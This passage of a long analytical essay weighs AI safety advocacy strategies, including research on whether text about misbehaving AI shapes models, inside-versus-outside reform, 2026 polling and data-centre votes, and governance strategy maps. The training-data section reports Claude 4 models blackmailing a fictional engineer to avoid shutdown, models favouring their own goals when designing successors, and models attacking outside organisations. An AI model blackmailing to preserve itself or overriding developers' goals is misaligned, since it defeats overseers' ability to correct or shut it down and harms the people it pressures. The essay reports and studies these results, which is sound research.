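The prominent text most open to the charge of despair is probably the post of 1 April 2022 in which Eliezer Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The title was partly a joke, but the pessimism was sincere. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply, summarises the post as claiming that humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a workable plan, and that the right response is to maximise the log odds of survival.

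The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives one point for each doubling of the odds:

log odds = log₂(p ÷ (1 − p))

Measured in log odds, raising the chance of survival from 1 to 2 percent adds about one point, while raising it from 50 to 51 percent adds only 0.06. Either change would save an expected 80 million of the 8 billion people now alive. Whatever raises the chance of survival most also raises the log odds most, so the measure doesn't change which action is best. Its main effect is to make a small improvement to terrible odds feel like an achievement.

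A sympathetic summary, *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, explains why someone might want Yudkowsky's framing. People who think they have no decent chance of success often do nothing, even when some actions would help more than others. They may become depressed or spend a tech salary on short-term pleasures. The framing gives them a goal they can still make progress towards. The post also tells readers not to stop trying and warns them against desperate or unethical schemes.

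Yudkowsky's later conduct doesn't look like surrender either. In a 2023 article, he called for a worldwide shutdown of advanced AI development. A forum discussion of the article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, notes that he wanted governments to be prepared to attack a rogue data centre. This position fits Amodei's complaint about extreme demands much better than his complaint about fatalism. MIRI has since put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, and Yudkowsky co-wrote a book to build support for a treaty.

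The charge therefore misdescribes what Yudkowsky asks people to do, though it could still be right about his effect on them. The reply to his post calls the framing "demotivating and depressing" and suggests "playing to your outs", a card player's phrase for finding the situations in which you could still win and playing as if you were in one. Both framings recommend much the same work. Reactions from a few readers aren't enough to show which one keeps more people working.

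People who despair of one method can also turn to another. MIRI lost hope that researchers would solve alignment in time and turned to advocating a treaty. If it was wrong about alignment, its pessimism may have drawn talented people away from useful research, even though they kept working.

In the same January essay, Amodei was fatalistic about a different method, calling it "fundamentally untenable" to stop AI or even slow it substantially. He considered its creation probably inevitable from the moment people invented the transistor. He allowed for only a slight slowdown, in which democracies would hold back authoritarian countries with export controls and use the lead they gained to be more careful. Less than eight months later, he was calling for a slowdown. The belief that nobody can slow AI can also be self-fulfilling, because governments that accept it have no reason to build the means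 to slow it.

### Do frightening messages make people give up?

Public health research gives little support to the idea that fear alone makes people passive. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 248 samples with more than 27,000 participants. Frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by about 0.29 standard deviations, a modest effect. The messages worked better when they included advice on what to do about the danger. The analysis found no circumstances in which they backfired.

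Most health messages ask for something an individual can do, such as taking a test. Climate change is a closer comparison for AI, because one person's actions make almost no difference and success depends on governments and companies. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 short interventions that experts had proposed. According to the data paper, *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*, 258 researchers collected responses in 63 countries between July 2022 and July 2023. More than 59,000 people were eligible for the analysis.

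One intervention presented facts about the effects of climate change in a gloomy style meant to provoke negative emotions. Others made the problem feel closer to home or asked people to write a letter to someone in a future generation. The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information online, and effort on a tedious task. Participants searched screens of numbers, and in return the project paid to plant trees.

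| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Gain over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Making climate change feel closer | 2.3% |
| Policy support | Writing to a future generation | 2.6% |
| Willingness to share information | Provoking negative emotions | 12.1% |
| Effort on the tree-planting task | None | None; several interventions reduced it |

The gloomy message increased sharing the most, but no intervention made people work harder. Campaigners who judge a frightening message by how widely it spreads may therefore overestimate its effect on action. But the result isn't good evidence that fear causes despair, since some of the other interventions also reduced effort, perhaps partly because participants were tired of the study by then. The effects were also mostly limited to people who already accepted that climate change was real.

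Gentler messages can also fail. A separate comparison, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, found that telling people their carbon footprint did not change their behaviour, although the US Environmental Protection Agency and the World Wildlife Fund promote the method.

These experiments are an imperfect guide to AI. They measured reactions to a single message, usually within minutes, while people in AI safety may hear predictions of extinction for years. Climate change is already visible, and most people know of something they could do about it. The studies also tested members of the public, not the few thousand researchers, officials and executives whose decisions affect AI directly, among whom despair would probably do the most harm.

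### Do AI systems learn to misbehave from warnings about AI?

Talk of doom might also be self-fulfilling in a more literal way. Language models learn from internet text, including science fiction about murderous machines and research papers about how AI could deceive people. Amodei suggests in his January essay that stories of AI rebellion could shape a model's expectations about its own behaviour and so cause it to rebel. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

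Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained small models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of text, varying only the material about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained further models on the ordinary text plus millions of synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems faced a high-stakes choice and behaved either badly or well.

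Tice and colleagues then asked each model thousands of questions with two possible answers. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it follow either the developers' goals or the model's own. They tested the models again after the kind of training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant. The table gives the share of misaligned answers on the questions that the synthetic documents covered.

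| What the model read about AI | Before assistant training | After assistant training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 41% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 31% |
| Extra bad examples throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Extra bad examples only in the last tenth | 67% | 47% |
| Extra good examples throughout | 9% | 12% |
| Extra good examples only in the last tenth | 6% | 20% |

The first two rows support the hypothesis, since a model trained on little text about AI chose the misaligned answer less often. But the filter removed neutral and favourable discussion along with the warnings, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from predictions of doom. A model given examples of bad behaviour throughout its training ended up better behaved than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning what bad behaviour looks like may make it easier to train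 away. When the examples came late in training, however, much of the harm remained.

Examples of well-behaved AI had a much larger effect than examples of badly behaved AI. A developer worried about gloomy text can therefore add documents about well-behaved AI to its training data, without asking anyone to stop publishing warnings. Doing so lowered average scores on general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points in these tests.

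Choosing between two written answers is very different from acting in the world, and the models were far weaker than frontier ones. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports a test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. After pretraining, OpenAI added roughly 340 million tokens of good or bad examples, then trained the model to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the good examples still helped and the bad ones hurt, but both effects were smaller.

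In more realistic tests, the difference mostly disappeared. The models trained on good and bad examples behaved about equally well in most conversations, and both did as well as or better than a model trained on neither. One exception was a blackmail scenario, where good examples helped more. When the three models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that training on text about alignment failures of either kind may simply have made the subject more prominent to the model.

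Anthropic puts more of the blame on text about AI. In tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. The company said publicly that the original source of this behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Euronews, 2026). Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give a fuller account in *Teaching Claude Why*. Claude's safety training consisted mostly of conversations and contained almost nothing about acting as an agent with software tools. They think the model, in an unfamiliar situation, fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI in a dramatic story behaves.

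To test this, Anthropic trained models on stories about admirable AI and documents about Claude's constitution, its statement of Claude's values. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. In related experiments, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that text about AI can improve a model, but weaker evidence about where the blackmail came from, because Anthropic did not retrain a model from scratch without the text about evil machines. By its own account, gaps in its safety training allowed the older expectations to affect the model's behavior.

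Later training can also undo the effects of documents a model was trained on earlier. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used a fictional task, choosing crews for trading voyages, so that the models' existing knowledge of AI would not affect the results. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about a charter of fair rules, then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When they replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit, the model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, though it still endorsed the charter when asked.

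If the same holds for text about dangerous AI, a developer's final stages of training matter far more than what people write on the internet. That would make gloomy essays less worrying, but it wouldn't be reassuring about alignment, because a few careless examples could also erase good values. Warnings would be hard to avoid in any case. Amodei's own essay describes several ways AI could decide to exterminate humanity, and the companies' incident reports describe real misbehaviour in detail. The public and other researchers need to read this material, and developers can filter or balance it before training.

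### When reassurance reduces action

People who think the danger is close to zero have as little reason to act as people who think nothing can help. The product in the formula at the start is small in both cases, because complacency lowers the first number and despair lowers the second.

Amodei himself wrote in January that in politics, enthusiasm about AI's opportunities had replaced concern about its risks. He said some US policymakers denied there were any risks and had largely rejected even modest proposals such as his for chip export controls. The timing suggests that complacency did at least as much as despair to prevent safeguards in 2025. It doesn't prove this, because money and rivalry with China also worked against them.

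Optimism can discourage action even when it is conditional. Amodei says humanity's odds are good "if we act decisively and carefully", but a legislator who remembers only the good odds may leave that action to the companies. The operational theory of change is more open to this misunderstanding than the case for a halt, because its message to outsiders is that capable people are already working on the problem.

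Test results can create the same false comfort inside a company. Kutasov and colleagues first tried to stop the blackmail by training Claude on scenarios closely resembling the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in very different situations, it still misbehaved far more often than later models trained on broader material. Kutasov and colleagues call the narrow method risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without greatly reducing it.

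## Does public opposition help or hinder reform from inside?

Some people who want safer AI think public pressure does more harm than good. They favour the inside game, asking companies and officials for changes that both might accept. Others prefer the outside game of protests, petitions and election campaigns. Each approach can help the other, since a company will accept independent tests more readily if the alternative is a ban. They can also hinder each other, for instance when safety researchers reassure the voters whom campaigners are trying to alarm.

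### The case for working inside

Employees of AI companies can study the most capable models before anyone else, which is why much of the best safety research happens at these companies. They may also learn about a danger months before the public does.

Even at a careless company, a small safety team might change important decisions. If the managers are in a hurry and will accept only safeguards that take little time or money, a handful of people who know the systems well could still do things that protesters outside the company cannot. They could build a monitor, run it on the riskiest models and collect evidence of misbehaviour. One of them could also warn the public if the company ignored an immediate threat.

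The Hugging Face incident suggests that reform from inside has limits. A team at OpenAI saw early signs of the problem weeks before the attack, but having staff so close to the problem did not prevent it.

Reform from inside has had more success with legislation. Advocates who asked officials only for transparency can claim some credit for the laws in California and New York, though neither law slows AI development.

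### The price of access

Employees of AI companies depend on their employer for their salary, shares and access to its models. Holly Elmore, the executive director of the campaign group PauseAI US, expects most of them to adopt the company's outlook before they can influence anything important. She guesses that, at best, one in ten researchers who joined a company for the sake of safety would stay committed and make a difference. She had earlier looked into similar plans to place animal advocates in US government agencies and concluded that the plans were a bad idea.

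Others reply that many people who took well-paid jobs to give money away have kept their values, and that employees also influence their colleagues. Neither side has good data. Elmore also objects that the public gains nothing from having people inside the companies if they sign confidentiality agreements and never tell outsiders what they know, and this objection is harder to answer.

People can also stay silent about what they really want in order to keep their access. In 2023 Leahy and Gabe, two advocates of a halt, accused much of the AI safety community of lying for influence, and called it cowardice. They had met many people who privately thought AI progress should stop but publicly endorsed only milder measures so that officials would take them seriously. Their main example was the response to new safety policies at companies such as Anthropic, which prominent researchers praised while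 keeping quiet about wanting a stop. Others then told Leahy and Gabe that their view was a minority one even among people worried about AI. Each person who hid this view made it harder for the next person to express it.

Several readers thought "lying" was the wrong word. One compared the practice to wanting a minimum wage of $20 an hour and campaigning for $15 because it has a better chance of passing. That is honest as long as the campaigner doesn't deny wanting $20. Another asked whether most people at these organisations believed that AI development should stop. If they didn't, they weren't hiding their views by staying silent.

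A better example of evasion is Sam Altman's testimony to the Senate in May 2023. A senator quoted his earlier statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then turned to the effect on jobs, and Altman talked about jobs too. He said his worst fear was causing "significant harm to the world" only after another witness, Gary Marcus, pointed out that he had not named it.

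By late 2026, company leaders and their staff spoke much more openly about catastrophe, so the charge is now somewhat weaker. It still applies to anyone who would support a universal halt but won't say so.

Safety work can also make a company look more responsible than it is, which Leahy and Gabe call "safety-washing". Elmore adds that most people don't find it intuitive to help build a dangerous technology in order to protect others from it. Voters who see worried experts working at AI companies may conclude that the danger is small or that the experts are insincere.

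### How outside pressure could backfire

In the 2023 debate over a pause, opponents of public campaigning accepted that pressure gets more done, but feared it would lead to the wrong measures. The most useful alignment research is technical and hard to explain, so a company worried about its image might replace its safety researchers with compliance and public relations staff. Governments might choose rules that look good over rules that work, as when environmental campaigns led to bans on plastic straws and to opposition to nuclear power. These critics also expected the public to demand an unconditional stop, because a pause that begins only when tests show danger is too complicated for a slogan. Politicians may also find it harder to compromise on a controversial issue than on one few voters are watching.

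The events of 2026 support only part of this. The White House Accord is an example of a visible response with little substance, since it came at the height of public alarm and no court can enforce it. But more complicated proposals, such as waiting periods, compute limits and safety thresholds, also received more attention that autumn than ever before, so alarm did not crowd them out. Anthropic also moved technical staff into safety and security work, the opposite of what the critics feared, though outsiders can't easily judge how useful that work is.

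Exaggeration is another danger. PauseAI, an international group that relies on public concern to bring about a treaty, once proposed that developers should need approval to train any model with more than a billion parameters (weights). The small models that Tice and colleagues trained for safety research had almost seven times as many. PauseAI also wanted to prohibit models expected to score above 86 percent on a common test of general knowledge unless their developers could guarantee safety. Many models have since passed that score without causing a catastrophe. A defender could say that the group simply wanted to freeze AI at its level of the time, but drawing the line too early makes a campaign's next warning less believable.

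Campaigners can alienate allies too. Some safety researchers found it demoralising to hear confident claims that their work was useless. Early protests took place outside the companies most concerned about safety, which could have put those companies at a disadvantage against careless ones. Critics of that choice were relieved when protesters later gathered at Meta instead.

### Elmore's replies

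Elmore argues that campaigners need only show that the public wants companies to prove their products are safe, and that experts and legislators can then work out the detailed policy. She prefers the demand for a pause because people understand it immediately and it moves the burden of proof from critics to companies.

Elmore's model is the animal welfare movement, where she used to work. The Humane League negotiates with food companies but also organises protests against them. More radical activists break into farms at night and film the conditions. A company is more willing to make a voluntary promise when refusing would bring protests and bad publicity. She thinks public pressure would similarly make AI companies more willing to admit outside evaluators.

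She also rejects the advice to save political support for a later pause, when AI would be more dangerous and a pause more useful. She argues that nobody can time public demands that precisely, and she expects a pause to become more popular as people hear the idea more often. Her argument against waiting is strong, because laws and treaties take years to negotiate. It is weaker against the worry about credibility, since repeating a warning helps only if people still trust the person giving it.

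Elmore considers politicisation the biggest risk. In 2023 she imagined Donald Trump adopting the slogan "Pause AI" and his opponents rejecting a pause in response. Trump instead became the most powerful opponent of a slowdown, but many Republican voters did not follow him, and the issue has become partisan more slowly among voters than among leaders. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac University poll of September 2026 in which 55 percent of Republicans and 85 percent of Democrats opposed an AI data centre in their community. Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, headlined the same Washington forum on AI.

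### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

Elmore's argument relies partly on what sociologists call the radical flank effect, in which a movement's radical wing changes how people see its moderates. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested this effect in two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate change.

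Simpson and colleagues had participants read about a moderate group, always described the same way, and another group in the same movement. They distinguished between radical tactics, such as destroying property, and a radical agenda. Support for the moderates rose when the other group used radical tactics, because participants saw the moderates as less radical by comparison and identified with them more. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect.

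Groups such as PauseAI pursue a radical aim, a global halt, with ordinary tactics. If the result applies to AI, their demand alone won't make a waiting period or outside audits seem moderate. Violence would be wrong whatever its effect on the moderates, and Feinberg and Willer found in earlier work that extreme protests reduce support for the movement that carries them out.

However, these experiments provide only limited evidence. They measured opinions just after people read a short description, and nobody had to vote or pass a law. The public may also see Anthropic as part of the industry that campaigners oppose rather than as the moderate wing of their movement. Contrast with more radical campaigners could still help independent groups that ask for stricter testing.

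### Open letters and dissenting staff

The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause got enormous attention, but no leading company paused. In the week after the letter, 58 to 61 percent of Americans polled by YouGov supported a pause, depending on the wording. Other researchers repeated the poll and got 51 percent. Public support for a pause was already high in 2023, so a lack of it cannot explain why governments did nothing.

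In October 2025 the institute published a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as Bannon, which showed that the idea could appeal to people with very different politics. The statement did not lead any developer to give up its plans. The Sanders-Casar bill proposed a similar ban 11 months later, but the timing doesn't show that the statement caused it.

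The employees' letter of July 2026 did better with the companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed its request for government help with pacing tools. So working at an AI company doesn't silence everyone. But the signatories asked for something their employers were willing to support and that didn't require any company to slow down. The letter may have made it easier for Amodei to call for a slowdown in September, but the Hugging Face incident happened around the same time, so nobody can say how much the letter contributed.

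Other employees took a greater risk by endorsing the bill while still working at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A larger number gave warnings without supporting a ban. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, but said the risk from present models was low. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes him and Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who called the current pace "frankly terrifying".

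These statements changed no company's basic strategy, but they were very useful to campaigners outside the companies. Sanders quoted Hubinger in his Senate speech, according to Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech*. A warning that AI could kill everyone is harder to dismiss when it comes from an Anthropic researcher than when it comes from an outsider.

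### What the data-centre votes changed

Opponents of data centres won binding decisions, which the open letters never did. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states voted on local data centre measures and approved limits almost everywhere. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) cites a campaign group's estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. In Piqua, Ohio, voters also removed three city commissioners who had approved a data centre for Meta.

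Measures restricting new data centres are likely to have little effect on AI development. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) notes that many apply only above a set size, often 25 megawatts, or for a limited time, such as 180 days. State law often protects approved projects. Existing data centres may become more valuable because new ones are harder to build, which would benefit the companies with the most computing power.

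*AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts. That is about 6 percent of the 38 gigawatts developers expected to open by 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic were also looking for smaller sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, some of which would fit under a 25-megawatt limit.

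Opposition can stop a data centre project without a formal ban, and its effects may take years to appear. A research group counted $156 billion of projects blocked in 2025, according to TechRadar (2026). Sunbury, Ohio, voted for a ban that blocks a $2 billion Amazon data centre due to start construction in 2028. If enough places do the same, computing power could eventually grow more slowly. So far, these campaigns have mainly changed the location of projects, with much less effect on what companies build.

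Politicians have also made concessions that fall short of what campaigners want. In a July poll cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), only 24 percent of Pennsylvania voters approved of how Governor Josh Shapiro was handling data centres. He changed his position, which satisfied some voters. But an opinion article in Common Dreams criticises the regulations he announced for still letting companies build more data centres in the state.

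### Where Sanders's figures come from

Sanders told the Senate on 2 December that 70 percent of Americans oppose AI data centres in their communities, and that 81 percent think Congress isn't doing enough to regulate AI. The first figure matches a Gallup poll from May. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their local area, and that 48 percent of all Americans were strongly opposed. Other polls that year gave broadly similar results.

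News reports of the speech don't name the poll behind the 81 percent, and pollsters who asked related questions got lower figures. In a summer survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 68 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In October, 54 percent of registered voters told Reuters/Ipsos that Congress was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, or at all, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. The questions differ, so neither figure refutes Sanders's, and all three show that most people want more regulation.

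His claim that 46 of 47 communities voted to restrict data centres probably comes from an Ohio Capital Journal count. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* cites that count as 47 measures, with 44 results against data centres, one in favour and two undecided. If both undecided measures went against data centres, the total would be 46. But the count was of measures, and one community can vote on several, as Wilmington, Ohio, did with four.

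Other counts differ because people disagree about which measures to include. The National Law Review reports that 40 of 41 went against data centres, and Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping* reports 43 of 44. The exact number matters little, since the industry won only once in each of these counts.

### Strong opinions, low priority

Support for slowing AI depends a lot on the question asked. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent of Americans said slowing development would be good and 13 percent said it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The rest were unsure or didn't answer. In a poll by the progressive firm Data for Progress, 68 percent of likely voters supported the Sanders-Casar bill. A Politico poll found less support for a pause on more advanced models, with 48 percent in favour and 31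 percent preferring continued development, as Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports. These polls show that more Americans favour restraint than oppose it, but not that two-thirds firmly want a ban.

People can also hold an opinion without voting on it. In *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, Boudreau (2026) found that only 16 percent of respondents named AI as a policy priority, more than double the share in December but far behind the cost of living and jobs. However, Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a major or crucial factor in their vote. An issue seems more important when people are asked about it by name than when they choose among many. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so it can't show how many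 voters were thinking about superintelligence.

### Jobs, power bills and loss of control

A campaign about jobs, electricity prices and children's safety can reach many more people than one about extinction. In an October poll, 65 percent of Americans saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, while 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Politicians who would ignore a campaign about extinction may therefore listen to the broader one.

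Most people seem to care about both of these concerns. In another poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

Anger about data centres doesn't necessarily make people more worried about losing control of AI. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to local data centres rose by 12 percentage points in four months, while wider views of AI stayed the same. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in October 2026, 62 percent of voters said AI could get out of control and endanger humanity, about the same share as in August 2025. These results suggest that the local campaigns attracted people with a different complaint and changed few minds about the technology.

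Opponents' explanations support this. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey that asked people to explain their opposition to data centers in their own words. The environment was mentioned by 28 percent, quality of life by 15 percent and utility costs by 10 percent, while only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or its makers. In a March poll reported by Quorum Report's *Poll finds 65 percent of Americans oppose construction of data centers* (2026), 72 percent of opponents chose electricity costs from a list of three reasons, none of which was about AI itself.

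A company can meet objections like these without making AI any safer. The Rainey Center, a policy group, found that support for data centres rose by a net 31 points when voters learned that modern ones recycle their water. In its poll, 48 percent of voters preferred protecting local electricity and water, even if that meant more data centres overseas, while 28 percent preferred making it easier to build in the United States. Moving data centres abroad would not reduce the risk of losing control of AI, and it would put chips beyond the direct reach of American inspectors.

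The industry has already begun to respond in this way. After the November votes, one trade group promised more transparency, investment in local communities and less strain on power and water supplies. House Democrats had earlier voted overwhelmingly for a Ratepayer Protection Act. Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium* describes the act as nonbinding suggestions to states and local governments. Even a strict law on electricity prices would still let developers train any model they liked.

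Age limits and rules for chatbots could protect children from products on sale, but they would not cover models that companies use only internally. A law that also covered those models would be more useful for preventing loss of control over AI, and parents could support it too.

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez tried to connect the two causes in March 2026. Their bill would stop the construction of AI data centres nationwide until federal law ensured, among other things, that AI was safe. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026) presents the bill as a way to slow AI and "give democracy a chance to catch up". Fortune (2026) judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber. But unlike the local measures, it includes a safety condition, which a developer could not avoid by moving to another town.

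## Which assumptions decide between reform and a halt?

The choice between reform and a halt depends mainly on five things that nobody can yet measure well: how hard alignment is, how soon dangerous systems will arrive, whether governments could verify a halt, how far ahead the leading country is, and whether effort on one strategy takes away from the other. The case for a halt is stronger if alignment is hard or dangerous systems will arrive soon. A halt that nobody can verify would mostly stop honest developers. The larger a country's lead, the longer it can slow down alone before it needs its rivals to agree.

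The choice between reform and a halt depends on a combination of assumptions. Someone who thinks alignment needs 30 years of research has little reason to demand a halt now if they also think dangerous AI is 50 years away. A halt may still appeal to someone who thinks alignment is easy, if they expect powerful AI to arrive soon, before the world has any defences against its misuse.

### Three strategies on a map

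A late-2024 comparison of three global AI governance strategies plots them against the difficulty of alignment and the time left before transformative AI. It defines transformative AI as a system that can fully replace a human remote worker at any task that matters to the economy or science.

Cooperative Development is the closest of the three to reform. Under this approach, governments use national laws and international agreements to keep trustworthy developers ahead of careless ones. The trustworthy developers build AI that protects everyone else, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do. Several projects run at once, so one project's failure need not be fatal.

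Under Strategic Advantage, the government takes control of AI companies and races to build aligned AI first. This is roughly the national project that MIRI considers very risky, though a small alliance could also run it.

A Global Moratorium slows or stops AI development above some level of capability worldwide, mainly by controlling computing power. It allows development to resume once researchers and governments have better safeguards.

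The comparison rates alignment difficulty from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, today's training methods are enough. At 4 to 7, developers also need methods that are still experimental, such as reading a model's internal workings or using AI to supervise other AI. At 8 to 10, either they need fundamentally new ideas or the problem has no solution. The table simplifies the comparison's map.

| Alignment difficulty | Under 5 years left | 5 to 20 years left | Over 20 years left |
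|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (1–3) | Strategic Advantage, or a moratorium if time is extremely short | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
| Moderate (4–7) | Strategic Advantage or a moratorium | Mostly Cooperative Development, with more government involvement | Cooperative Development |
| Hard (8–10) | Moratorium | Moratorium, especially with under 10 years left | Cooperative Development |

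Cooperation works best when there is plenty of time for regulators to learn, researchers to try new approaches and society to adopt defences. With little time, companies and countries feel more pressure to race, and dangerous abilities may spread before anyone can defend against them. A single government project could keep those abilities to itself and act quickly. But if alignment is very hard, even the winner of the race loses control of its AI, and only a moratorium avoids that outcome.

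The map is based only on its writers' judgement, not on data. It also assumes that all three strategies are feasible and that the reader has no prior preference among them. The comparison separately ranks the strategies by how easily advocates could get governments to adopt them, and a moratorium comes last. It also warns that a moratorium that only partly works, and slows the most careful developers most, could be much worse than not attempting one.

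### Where the evidence of 2026 points

Expected timelines have shortened, moving towards the left of the map. *Against Moloch 38*, a newsletter issue, quotes an update in which the AI Futures Project reports that its timelines "got slightly shorter" and that it is somewhat more confident in them. AI's growing role in AI research also suggests shorter timelines. This evidence doesn't prove that transformative AI is less than five years away, but it makes it unwise to plan only for the longer timelines in the right-hand columns.

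The evidence on difficulty is more mixed. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models attacked outside organisations despite the companies' standard safety training, so the easy row looks less plausible than it did in 2024. Chen and colleagues' experiment with AI researchers fits the moderate row, because newer methods greatly reduced known failures. But similar results could appear if the hard row were correct, as long as people can still check what the systems do.

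Taken at face value, this puts us in the box for moderate difficulty and little time, where the map's only options are a national race or a moratorium. Both look hard. If ChinaTalk's estimate of the American lead is right, a national project would have only months to align its systems before a rival caught up, and China still has not agreed to a moratorium.

The map treats the time left as fixed, but pacing and pauses are meant to increase it, so the map may be less discouraging for reformers than it seems. Someone who expects transformative AI in four and a half years could reach the middle column with the one-year delay that Larsen and Dean hope to get from a cap on capability research. Someone who expects it in two years would need a delay of more than three years. A halt lasting decades would move the world to the right-hand column, where Cooperative Development does best however hard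 alignment is. A moratorium can therefore make careful development possible later. According to the comparison, governments could switch from a moratorium to careful development, but an overhang could build up in the meantime.

### The case that AI is normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the premise that both camps share. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

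Their main argument is that AI's effects will arrive slowly, because a better method changes little until somebody builds a useful product with it and organisations change how they work. American factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, because owners first had to redesign buildings, jobs and training around it. A survey in August 2024 found that 40 percent of US adults had used generative AI, but its use came to only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Adoption is even slower in dangerous settings such as hospitals, where mistakes can do serious harm and regulators monitor the work.

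They also doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea. They think what matters is power, meaning the ability to change the world, and that people have always gained power through tools. AI should therefore be compared with people who use AI. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. An AI that raised more donations than human fundraisers would not refute the prediction about persuasion, because people often give to charity willingly.

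Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to demand proof that a system works in minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would never be given a bigger job. Engineers can also add audits, automatic shut-offs and strict limits on each system's access. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that researchers could determine whether it is.

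Their alternative to restriction is resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. Most of the policies they propose would be useful whatever AI turns out to be. These include early-warning systems, compulsory incident reporting, whistleblower protection, more technical expertise in government and better defences against cyberattacks. They also favour open releases of models and competition among regulators, but admit that these could make a superintelligence harder to control.

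Narayanan and Kapoor oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands, which they call nonproliferation. They argue that the necessary knowledge is already widespread and that enforcement would have to become harsher as training got cheaper. If everyone relied on a few approved models, one flaw could affect everyone. This argument counts against requiring licences to build frontier models as well as against a halt, so the essay supports the reformers only in part. Amodei's proposal to let the government block training runs would worry Narayanan and Kapoor too.

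### How the view has held up

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, restated their thesis that AI is a normal technology and explained why they see little middle ground between it and *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid change. Their emphasis has since shifted. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from May 2026, points out that slow adoption gives no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for a company to reorganise. Whether misuse causes disaster depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

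In the May essay, Kapoor and Narayanan also estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier, so keeping a dangerous ability secret would delay its spread by only that long. They would use those months to strengthen hospitals, schools and power grids. This is a good argument against relying on secrecy while companies continue to advance, but it is weaker against a universal halt, because the leaders would stop producing new abilities for others to copy. They also argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, which understates the importance of advanced chips for frontier training.

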